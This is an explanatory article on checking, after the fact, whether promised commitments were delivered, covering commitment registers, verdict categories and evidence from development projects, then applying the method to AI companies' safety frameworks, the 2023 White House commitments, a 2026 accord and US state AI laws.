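# Checking after a project whether promised commitments were delivered, and applying the method to AI safety commitments

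## What it means to check a promise after the work is done

Organisations often make promises to win permission, money or trust. A housing developer offers trees and wildlife measures to get planning permission, a company taking over a rival commits to keeping a factory open, and AI companies publish safety commitments about the models they release. Organisations usually get the permission or money before they deliver what they promised. Once the work has ended, an evaluator can compare what they delivered with what they promised.

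A commitment is a statement, made before or during a project, by an identifiable party that it will do, provide or refrain from something. "The estate will be a haven for wildlife" is not a commitment, because nobody in it promises to do anything. A commitment to refrain from something is awkward to check, because the evaluator has to establish that it did not happen at any point in the period, which a single visit cannot show.

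An ex-post evaluation takes place after a project has closed, often years later. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), a reference work for aid agencies, defines it as any evaluation after completion, whether directly afterwards or some time later. The Adaptation Fund's *Ex Post Evaluation* (2024), a guidance note, narrows the term to evaluations three to five years after closure. The fund pays for projects that help vulnerable developing countries adapt to climate change, and its return visits are a good illustration of what evaluators can and cannot find out years later.

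### Monitoring, audit and impact evaluation

Monitoring happens while the work is under way. Project staff track spending and progress against the plan so that they can correct course. If they keep records, the ex-post evaluator can use them later.

A financial audit checks whether the spending followed the applicable rules. The OECD distinguishes this from performance auditing, which also covers relevance, efficiency and effectiveness and so is closer to evaluation. A financial auditor can therefore properly accept an invoice for 40 trees even if all the trees are dead.

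Impact evaluation measures what changed because of the project. This requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, which evaluators call the counterfactual. Evaluators can't observe the counterfactual directly, so they usually look for a substitute, such as a comparison group of similar places or people that the project did not reach.

An evaluator can answer "Was it delivered?" without a comparison group, because the promise itself sets the standard. If a developer promised 40 trees and the evaluator finds 36, the shortfall is four, whatever happened on other estates. To answer "Did it help?", the evaluator needs a comparison group. Suppose a bat detector on the estate picked up 12 passes a night before the developer put up bat boxes and 10 a night afterwards. If the figure fell from 12 to 5 on similar estates without boxes, the boxes probably helped. If it had instead risen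 from 12 to 18 on the estate and by just as much on the others, the boxes would probably have added nothing. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group, which reviews the bank's own projects, likewise lists assessment against stated objectives and counterfactual analysis as separate approaches.

The distinction is less clear when a promise is about an effect. Checking "Bat activity will be higher in 2030 than in 2025" still takes only two counts. But "Our boxes will increase bat activity" is a claim about cause, which an evaluator cannot settle without some kind of comparison.

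### Whether the thing exists, works and has lasted

An evaluator should record separately whether a promised bat box exists, works and has lasted, because the answers often differ. The box exists if it hangs on the tree, works if a bat can get into it, and has lasted if a bat can still get into it years later.

A check after a project ends can give a different result from one made during it. The Adaptation Fund (2026), summarising its first six ex-post evaluations, describes a 2023 visit to eleven weather stations in Argentina's Buenos Aires Province that had served one of its projects. INTA, a national technology institute, had kept maintaining its five stations from its own budget, and all five worked. An agency based 600 km away, with little money for field surveys, had run the other six, and none of them worked. A count during the project would presumably have found all eleven working,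 but the later visit found only five, or 45%. Neglect was only part of the reason. The six failed stations also relied on 2G mobile data and would have needed an upgrade to feed the region's current early warning system.

The date of the visit therefore determines what an evaluator can see. At handover, an evaluator can confirm that the promised thing exists and basically works, but can only predict whether it will last. The GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *LDCF SCCF Annual Evaluation Report 2021* covers 18 adaptation projects from other climate funds that finished that year. Evaluators found satisfactory outcomes in 78% of them, but judged the results likely to last in only half of those they rated for this. Those ratings were made at the end of the projects, and nobody can tell how accurate they are until someone returns to check.

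The problem remains even if evaluators return after three to five years. In the Anseba region of Eritrea, an Adaptation Fund project gave several villages solar panels and batteries. About five years after the project closed, the batteries stopped working, and households and a school that had grown used to light after sunset lost it. Evaluators would have found everything in order in year three, and by year seven they might have found new batteries and concluded that the system had lasted. The fund calls its evaluation window subjective for this reason.

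Waiting longer causes other problems, because staff move on and memories fade. The Adaptation Fund advises the organisations that run its projects to keep all project records for five years after closure, so a team that arrives in year seven may find the replacement batteries but no record of who bought them. Some promises also leave nothing to inspect. If a developer promised not to fell trees during the nesting season, visiting the finished estate three years later won't show whether the promise was kept, so the evaluator has to rely on dated records and on people who were there.

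The fund's six cases should not be used to calculate a success rate, because the fund looked for projects that had the most to teach and data good enough to evaluate. It also does not recommend a full evaluation where a project reported no results at completion. The fund acknowledges the selection bias but does not say in which direction. The bias probably makes the portfolio look better than it is, since it excludes projects that had poor data or reported no results.

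### Turning a promise into register entries

A developer might write in a planning statement, "We will plant 40 trees, install 10 bat boxes and provide improved habitat." That sentence contains three promises. A commitment register lists each promise as a separate, checkable item, with its source, date, wording and a test of whether it was delivered.

| Entry | Wording | Source and date | Test of delivery |
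|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "40 trees" | Planning statement, 3 March 2021 | Count living trees from the planting list, inside the site boundary, three years after completion |
| 2 | "10 bat boxes" | Planning statement, 3 March 2021 | Count boxes on site with a clear entrance, on the same visit |
| 3 | "improved habitat" | Planning statement, 3 March 2021 | None stated |

Even counting the trees takes some thought. Before the visit, while nobody yet knows which answer would favor the developer, the evaluator has to specify in the entry whether to count saplings that were planted but died and mature trees that were there before construction. An evaluator who cares about both planting and survival would split entry 1 in two, with one count at handover and another several years later.

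"Improved habitat" can't be checked as written, because it doesn't specify which species the habitat should be improved for, by how much, or compared with what. To make it checkable, someone has to set an indicator (the thing to measure), a baseline (its value before the work) and a threshold. An ecologist might mark out ten squares of meadow before construction and find an average of 8 plant species per square. The ecologist could then write into the register that the promise requires an average of at least 12 in the same squares, in the same month, in the third summer after completion. This can be checked by counting, as with the trees, but the count is only a proxy for improved habitat, since several of the new species could be weeds. The OECD warns that any indicator is approximate and needs interpretation.

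The measure has to be chosen before work starts. Anyone who chooses it afterwards can pick whatever happened to go up, and on most sites something will have. Butterflies may have increased, for example, while birds declined. A baseline is also hard to recover once the site has been bulldozed. If nobody fixed a measure in advance, the evaluator should not invent one in year three and then report a pass or a fail.

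The same difficulty arises with safety frameworks, the policies in which AI companies state which severe risks they will test for and what they will do if they find them. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) suggest translating a framework into separate controls and checking whether the company has implemented each one. The list of controls is in effect a commitment register. They accept that where the wording is too vague for this, a reviewer may have to report that they cannot determine compliance.

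### Four verdicts and the choice of denominator

Each entry in the register ends with one of four verdicts:

- Delivered: the evidence meets the test in full.
- Partly delivered: the evidence meets some of it, as with 36 living trees out of 40.
- Not delivered: the evaluator had adequate evidence, and it shows that the promised thing is missing or fails the test.
- Cannot be verified: the evidence does not settle the matter either way.

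"Not delivered" and "could not be verified" are different findings, though evaluators are sometimes tempted to merge them. An evaluator who searches the whole site and finds no bat boxes has evidence that the developer did not install them, but one who is kept out by a locked gate does not. The Adaptation Fund's evaluators kept the two findings separate in Mauritania, where they marked small businesses in three communities as operational, partially operational, not operational or "could not be validated".

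The delivery rate is the share of checked items that the evaluator found delivered, and it means little without a statement of what went into the count. Suppose that the developer made 20 promises across the whole estate, and that the evaluator finds 9 delivered, 3 partly delivered, 2 not delivered and 6 that cannot be verified. With credit only for full delivery, the same findings give these rates:

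| Treatment of the 6 unverifiable items | Calculation | Delivery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 9 ÷ 14 | 64% |
| Count them as failures | 9 ÷ 20 | 45% |
| Count them as delivered | 15 ÷ 20 | 75% |

Giving half credit for partly delivered items would raise the 64% to 75% and the 45% to just under 53%. All these figures are arithmetically correct.

The bottom two rows of the table show that, with full credit only, the true rate must lie between 45% and 75%. Dropping the unverifiable items gives a figure in between, but assumes that the developer kept those promises about as often as the ones the evaluator could check. That assumption is generous when items can't be verified because of vague wording or missing paperwork. Dropping them also rewards the developer for losing records. If the records and physical traces of the two failures disappear, those items become unverifiable, the calculation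 becomes 9 ÷ 12, and the developer's rate rises from 64% to 75% even though there are no more trees. Counting unverifiable items as failures removes that reward, but it blames the developer for locked gates and the evaluator's short budget. It is more sensible to publish all four counts and let readers see both rates.

What the evaluator counts can affect the result even more than how they treat gaps. Suppose they find 36 trees and all 10 bat boxes but have no way to judge the habitat. The developer delivered 46 of the 50 promised trees and boxes, or 92%, but fully delivered only one of its three promises, or 33%. Both figures are accurate, so a press office could quote the first and a residents' association the second, giving very different impressions of the same estate.

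### Keeping a promise and promising enough

A compliance review checks whether an organisation did what it said it would do, while an adequacy review checks whether what it promised was enough. In a compliance review, a developer could fell 300 mature trees to build the estate and still score full marks on entry 1 by planting the 40 saplings it promised. Homewood and colleagues make the same distinction for AI companies, and define adequacy as whether a company's framework, and the way the company implements it, can contain the risks of the system in question.

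The Adaptation Fund's evaluators repeatedly found a gap between what a project put in place and what it achieved. In north-eastern Argentina, households received water tanks, maintained them and used them through droughts. But the droughts were worse than the designers had expected, and the tanks were too small to also water the commercial gardens, as planned. At Manase in Samoa, the project's wave breakers redirected the waves and sped up erosion on neighbouring beaches. A check only of whether the structures stood where planned would have missed this. In Buenos Aires Province, by contrast, farmers still had better climate information than before the project, even though six of the weather stations had stopped working.

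Compliance is easier to establish than adequacy, because the evaluator needs only the text of the promise and evidence of what happened. Judging adequacy requires a view on how much is enough, and reasonable people dispute that. But if the delivery rate is the only measure, developers can score well by promising little. A developer that promises 10 trees and plants 10 gets 100%, while one that promises 60 and plants 45 gets 75%, despite planting 35 more trees. A delivery rate is therefore a poor way to rank promisers unless their promises were of similar size.

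### The kinds of evidence

Evaluators use four kinds of evidence, whatever the promise. They read records such as permits, invoices and completion reports. A check that relies only on documents is called a desk review. They carry out field inspections, visiting the place where the promised thing should be and examining it, as researchers have done on new housing estates in England. They survey affected parties, the people or organisations the promise was meant to benefit or protect, asking many of them the same questions. They also interview a smaller number of those people, along with staff who worked on the project, at greater length.

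The Adaptation Fund starts with a desk review, then sends its evaluators into the field to test what the documents led them to expect. Comparing sources in this way is called triangulation, and it is useful only if the sources are unlikely to share the same error. A nursery's delivery note and an outsider's count of the trees meet that condition fairly well, but the developer's planting report and press release do not, because both probably draw on the same spreadsheet.

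## What AI companies have promised and which promises can be checked

AI companies have made safety promises to two American presidents, at an international summit and to the public, and several governments have since written similar duties into law. Before entering a promise in a commitment register, an evaluator needs to know who promised what, whether the promise still stands, and what evidence would show that the company kept it.

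### Public promises from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed eight voluntary commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more companies, among them Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, joined that September. The companies promised to:

- have insiders and outsiders attack their models before release to find weaknesses, which the industry calls red-teaming
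- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights, the files that hold what a model has learned
- give outsiders an incentive to find and report flaws
- develop ways of marking AI-generated content, such as watermarks
- publish what their models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for
- give priority to research on the risks AI poses to society
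- build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

Most of these promises came with no test of whether they were delivered. A year later, in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks the companies' safety work, gave the example of several companies that ran "bug bounties", which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but excluded many flaws in the AI models themselves. He thought that even these bounties arguably complied.

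The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, were more specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below thresholds set in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists twelve signatories that published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. It lists six more that had promised one but not published it: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The delivery rate for the promise to publish is therefore 12 out of 18, or 67%. Counting only frameworks published on time would give a lower rate, since xAI did not release its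 final version until August 2025.

The frameworks, which include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, contain further promises, mostly about severe risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Each company writes its own framework and can change it.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (Western Journal, 2026) quotes the accord's four layers of controls. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works, have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls, and designate an independent board committee to oversee everyone involved.

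The Accord is voluntary. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" but the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The Accord also sets up no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so six auditors could check six different things. Evaluators should copy the wording from the Accord itself, because Duball's article quotes a promise that models will not access technical systems "in intended ways", where the Accord has "unintended".

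The Accord had no deadlines until officials and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The White House statement lists SpaceX where the Accord listed xAI.

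### The laws that now overlap with the promises

The Accord says only that it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's briefing, contrasts this with a wave of state laws on the same subjects. Three states have comprehensive laws for developers of the most powerful models. In early December 2026 they stood as follows:

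| Law | Takes effect | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Outside audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

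The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the New York, Illinois and California laws, all of which require large developers to publish a safety framework. The New York and Illinois laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and their heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California also passed laws in 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors.

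New York's preparations are furthest along. Governor Hochul signed the final text of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and the state opened a registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large developers must register by 1 January 2027. They must also send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A week after the portal opened, the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

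Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the duties to publish a framework, comply with it and undergo an annual audit begin only on 1 January 2028, so the lack of an Illinois audit in 2027 should not count against a company.

The audit report will have to state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the requirements and describe any material departures from them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the developer to keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. That would help with the problem of lost records, but the public gets only a redacted version and cannot get the full one through state freedom of information requests.

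The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Under the Act's timetable, these duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine developers began a year later. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, but signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria.

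The American state laws could still change. An executive order of December 2025 directed the US Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement that would treat some of them as overridden. Neither is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted at the end of November. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would bar states from adding duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, though one of its two sponsors now wants to let stronger state laws stand.

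The most important change for an evaluator is that some of these laws make a company's own framework enforceable. California can fine a developer for violating the framework it wrote, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The Illinois law imposes a similar duty and also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but probably also to write them less precisely, since an attorney general can enforce a precise promise more easily.

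### Four kinds of promise

Promises differ in what an evaluator has to find out and when. The Accord and the White House's December statement about it contain an example of each kind of promise.

| Kind of promise | Wording | When an evaluator can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated act | "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026" | Once the date has passed |
| Continuing practice | "Implement robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models" | At any time, but only for the period examined |
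| Conditional promise | "that any issues are remediated" | Once an issue has arisen |
| Statement of aim | "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" | The meeting can be checked, but a missed meeting does not break the promise |

A promise to do something by a set date is the easiest kind to check. On 1 January 2027 each company will either have a signed contract with an auditor or not. Outsiders may still be unable to tell, because the reported terms do not require a company to publish the contract or name the auditor. The test is also easy to pass, since a company could hire an auditor on 30 December without giving it anything to review.

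A continuing practice has to hold on every day of the period, so spot checks can miss a failure. If a company's monitoring stops working for one week in a year, an evaluator who checks on one random day has about a 2% chance of noticing, and one who checks on twelve random days has about a 21% chance. A complete log that the company could not have edited afterwards would be far better evidence. The Accord's commitment is also hard to check because nobody has said what makes controls "robust".

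A company that states an aim promises only to try. The White House said that the companies would aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the Accord. If a committee has not met by then, the evaluator should record this but cannot call it a broken promise. The Accord's separate promise to designate the committee is firm, but a company could keep it even if the committee never met. The evaluator should list statements of aim separately and leave them out of the delivery rate.

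### Why a conditional promise may never come up for testing

A conditional promise takes the form "if A happens, we will do B". A company can keep or break it only if A happens, so until then the company's conduct cannot show whether it would keep its word. The housing developer from the previous section might promise to replace any tree that dies within five years. If all 40 trees survive, nobody learns whether the developer would have replaced a dead one.

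The best-known promises in AI safety are conditional, such as the promise to pause if a model becomes too dangerous for the available safeguards. A company that has never paused may have kept that promise because the condition has not occurred, or broken it by not admitting that the condition has occurred. An evaluator therefore has to establish whether the condition occurred before checking whether the company paused.

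Usually the company itself finds out whether the condition has occurred, because it tests its own models. A company that tests less often or less thoroughly is less likely to discover that it has to stop. The Illinois duty to report critical safety incidents has the same weakness. The 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so if its monitoring is poor, the 72 hours may never begin. To check such a promise, an evaluator needs evidence that the company looked for the condition, such as dated test results, and evidence of what it did next.

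The evaluator can also check whether the company is ready to act, for example whether it has named the person who can stop a training run and has rehearsed stopping one. The evaluator should record this in the register as evidence about preparation, not as delivery.

Promises whose conditions have not occurred need their own category, "not triggered", alongside the four verdicts. Suppose a framework contains 20 promises, 8 of them not triggered, and the evaluator finds that 6 of the other 12 were delivered. The delivery rate is 50% without the untriggered promises, but 70% if they count as delivered. A company could raise the second figure further by adding promises about events that will probably never happen.

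### What twelve safety frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, tried to establish how much the twelve published frameworks promise by assessing them against 65 criteria. The criteria come from a set of proposals that adapt risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the framework states the maximum risk the company will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

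The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. For each criterion, a company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0 means the framework does not mention the matter, 50% means a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means the highest possible standard. Firm wording such as "we will" earned more than "we may consider". One researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores. The researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so anyone can check them.

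The median company scored 18% overall. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion. If one company scored 75% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scored 10% and 50%, the ceiling would be the average of 75% and 50%, or 62.5%, while the companies themselves would average 42.5% and 30%. Across all 65 criteria, the ceiling was 54%, three times the median score.

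| Group of criteria | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The median alone does not show that the companies were careless, because the standard was deliberately demanding and industries such as aviation had decades to develop theirs. The peer ceiling is stronger evidence, because it contains only provisions that some AI company had already published. The gap was widest in governance, where other industries offer plenty of models to copy, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. But no company has put all the best provisions into practice together, so the 54% is better evidence of what companies could commit to on paper than of what they could carry out.

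The study measured what the frameworks contained and could not establish whether companies followed them, so these scores are not delivery rates. xAI's framework, for instance, committed it to sharing test results, but the company released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The scores would be too low for a company with good unpublished practices and too high for one that made good promises and ignored them. The study also did not assess whether a promised process was any good, so a company could get credit for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold was too high to catch anything.

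The study's finding about wording matters more to an evaluator than its ranking. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major actions, including pausing development, and left it unclear who would make the final decision. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Many promised to develop protections later instead of specifying them in advance. Stelling and colleagues conclude that this vagueness makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

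They are right, and the problem does not depend on their scoring system. If a company says that it "may consider" pausing, it complies whether or not it pauses. No evidence could show that it had broken its word, so the statement should be left out of a delivery rate. The researchers accept that companies may have good reasons for keeping some discretion while the technology is so uncertain. But a company could keep that discretion and still promise to record each decision, the reasons for it and the name of the person who made it, which an evaluator could check.

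The order of the companies deserves less weight. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, a separate project that looked at more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this, but that score still warrants some caution.

### Promises rewritten before they fall due

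Companies sometimes weaken a promise in their frameworks before anyone can test it. Stelling and colleagues found several revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. When a company does not publish a list of its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

The most prominent case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The SaferAI study scored version 2.2, from May 2025, which version 3 replaced in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that month that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

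The argument for this change is that if a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones may carry on and overtake it, and the world may be no safer. A company that expects this might also prefer to withdraw its pledge openly rather than keep one it does not intend to honour.

The objection is that a promise to pause matters most when competition is fierce, and the new condition removes it then. Stelling and colleagues had already criticised frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors, because every company could use the others to justify lowering its standards. The new condition is also harder to check. An evaluator has to decide how large a lead is "significant" and establish how far ahead Anthropic is, which requires information about rivals' unreleased models.

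An evaluator should generally judge conduct by the version of a commitment in force at the time. Suppose Anthropic had trained a model from December 2025 to April 2026. If its safeguards had fallen short of the old policy's requirements in January, the old pledge to pause would apply, and the company could not use the February revision to excuse a failure to stop. If the shortfall had arisen only in March, the new version would apply. Judging all conduct by the newest version would let a company escape a broken promise by editing it afterwards, while always using the first version would punish it for correcting mistakes, including thresholds that turned out to be too lax.

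A promise that a company drops or weakens should stay in the register, marked "withdrawn" with the date, because people may have relied on it. An AI company can usually weaken a promise on its own, whereas a housing developer who won permission by promising 40 trees normally needs the council's agreement before planting only 20. From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to publish any material change to their framework within 30 days, with a justification, but they will not need anyone's consent. Evaluators should therefore save a dated copy of every version.

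The way an evaluator counts withdrawn promises can greatly change a company's delivery rate. If a company makes 20 promises, withdraws 5 and delivers 12 of the remaining 15, it has delivered 80% of the promises still in force but 60% of those it originally made. The evaluator should publish both figures and say which withdrawn promises the company replaced with something stronger.

xAI's framework presents a more difficult case. The company's draft contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities, according to the SaferAI study, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. xAI could fairly reply that a draft is not yet a commitment, and an evaluator should not record a broken promise. But the register should show both versions and the release date of Grok 4, because anyone who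 read only the final framework would not know that xAI had ever proposed a limit that its own model went on to exceed.

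## Evidence from records and self-reports

Once an evaluator has a register of promises, the easiest way to start filling it in is to read the organisation's own records of its work. But the people who wrote those records usually had a stake in the result, so the evaluator also needs a way to test their account.

### How the World Bank checks its own projects

The World Bank lends to governments for projects such as roads, schools and water systems. When a project closes, the bank's staff write an Implementation Completion and Results Report, or completion report. It covers what the project did, what it achieved and how its objectives changed. The staff also rate the project's outcome, the bank's performance and the quality of the monitoring. The bank publishes the report when it goes to the board.

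Independent reviewers then check the report. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Guidance Manual for Independent Evaluation Group Validators* (2024) sets out the steps:

1. A reviewer reads the completion report alongside the loan or grant agreement, the original project plan and the bank's strategy for the country.
2. The reviewer interviews the last person to lead the project team, without revealing the draft review or the proposed ratings. If the team leader does not respond within 10 business days, the reviewer can go ahead without the interview.
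3. A senior evaluator reads the same documents and questions the draft until the two agree. A coordinator or manager then checks it.
4. The regional director responsible for the project normally has 10 business days to comment, and can invite the borrower to comment too.
5. The reviewer corrects any mistakes, changes the ratings if the comments justify it, and explains the changes to the director.

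The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group does a desk review of every completion report within 180 days of receiving it. Its *IEG Annual Report 2025* (2025) counts 307 of these reviews in the 2025 fiscal year. For about 20% of projects, the group also carries out a field-based assessment, in which evaluators visit sites and interview people involved in the project. They can do this at any time after staff finish the completion report.

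A desk review can catch overstated success. Suppose a project promised to connect 10,000 homes to piped water, cut the target to 6,000 halfway through, and then reported complete success. The reviewer has the original agreement and can see both targets. The reviewer can also notice if the staff credited the project with an improvement that had other likely causes. Reviewers also rate the quality of the completion report, so staff who offer thin evidence get a poor mark.

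But the reviewer would not find out that half the taps were dry. The manual tells reviewers they need not look for evidence beyond the listed documents and the interview. The staff wrote the completion report and the interviewee led them, so the two sources could easily share the same error. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group accepts this limit and describes the review as a validation of the bank's self-evaluation, not an independent evaluation of the project.

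One test of the system is how often reviewers lower the ratings that staff gave their own projects. The total of 307 reviews shows only how many reports the group checked. But an outsider can compare the two sets of ratings, because the bank publishes the completion reports and the group publishes its reviews of all projects that closed from fiscal 2011 onward. If reviewers lowered 30 of 300 ratings, staff might have rated the other 270 projects fairly, or the reviewers might have found nothing in the staff's own documents to contradict those ratings. Field visits to a random sample of the 270 would help show which explanation is right.

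The World Bank's private-sector arm, the International Finance Corporation, is a closer parallel to AI companies because its records contain commercial secrets. Its staff write full self-evaluations of only some investments. The bank's Independent Evaluation Group says it selects these through a random sample of about 40% of mature investments, which prevents staff from submitting only their successes. The group checked 74 of these self-evaluations in fiscal 2025. The public cannot see the self-evaluations or the group's verdicts on them, so outsiders have to trust the group.

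### A dispute over projects that were said to have lasted

The Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in developing countries, has argued with critics about how much can be proved from documents. In 2019 its evaluation office reported on 53 completed projects and concluded that most had lasted. Of the projects that evaluators had rated sustainable at closure, 84% still had satisfactory outcomes later, compared with 55% of those rated unsustainable. The office said it had used 61 field verification reports, and that visits to 81% of the projects took place at least four years after completion.

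Two critics tried to reproduce this result for the 17 projects on cutting greenhouse gas emissions. For 14 of them, they found only evaluations written when the project ended. For eight, they found no public document confirming how anyone had checked the project in the field. They also found no account of how evaluators had chosen sites or interviewees after the projects closed. They concluded that the Facility had estimated rather than measured whether its projects would last.

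The critics also found weak evidence in individual reports. In one, evaluators claimed that a renewable energy project in China had achieved 363% of its target for avoided emissions, but their calculation used data from all the wind farms in the country. In Mexico, evaluators studied three farms and extrapolated the rise in income to a much larger group. A reviewer could have spotted both problems without visiting the projects, as long as the reports described their methods.

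The Facility's evaluators have since extended their analysis to 62 projects. They started with more than 1,700 completed projects, of which 147 had received a later evaluation or field check. They dropped 35 because the check came less than two years after completion, and another 50 mainly because the reports contained too little information about whether the results had lasted. On average, the last field visit to the remaining 62 took place six years after completion. The risks to the results had eased since completion in about two thirds of the projects and grown in about one sixth. By the later evaluation, 31% of the projects had achieved more than they had at completion.

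These figures are evidence against the idea that projects generally fail once funding ends. They are weaker evidence about the average project, because the 62 are fewer than 4% of those completed and had better than average prospects from the start. The Facility's evaluators acknowledge this, and that most of the visits had another purpose, usually research on a wider theme. The analysis was a desk review of other people's field reports.

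The two sides also seem to disagree about whether a later evaluation counts as going back if it doesn't measure whether the results lasted. Both discuss a project in India to capture methane from coal beds. A later evaluation estimated that the project's influence was cutting emissions by 0.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, assuming it deserved credit for half of a wider saving of 1 million tonnes. The Facility counts this as evidence from after completion, but the critics object that nobody had verified that the capture was continuing.

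The critics' strongest point is that an outsider who cannot obtain the field report has to enter "cannot be verified" in the register, even if an evaluator made the visit. But the critics' failure to find evidence does not show that the projects failed, and the Facility's analysis includes cases that support each side. One project set up 18 stations around the Caribbean to monitor sea level. A completion report could accurately have listed all 18, but three years later none was transmitting data consistently because nobody had paid to maintain the network.

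### Scoring AI companies from what they publish

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is in effect a completion report on the commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023. The companies did not have to write one themselves. The paper uses only what they had published about themselves by 31 December 2024. It covers the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

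The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, based on the wording of the commitments. One indicator was whether the company had a programme to detect insider threats, meaning staff who might steal or leak a model. A company scored 1 if its published documents showed that it had met the indicator, and 0 if not. The researchers searched by hand and with an AI search tool, and ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis.

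Two of the four researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and all four settled the rest together. That agreement is respectable, given that two people tossing coins would agree about half the time, but the scoring still depended a lot on judgement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments and ask, for instance, what would count as "protecting children".

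OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%. The average is given as 53.3% in the published paper's results section, 54% in its abstract and 52% on the journal's web page. The 16 scores listed in the text average 52.5%, probably because of a misprint. Changing Adobe's score from the listed 36.7% to 50% would bring the overall average to 53.3% and make the average for the companies that signed in September 2023 match the published figure.

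The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on all three indicators, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two out of three. The paper again gives two averages, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The second cannot be right, because the other five companies met at most two indicators each, which limits the average to 10 out of 48, or 20.8%. The 17% is consistent with the other details.

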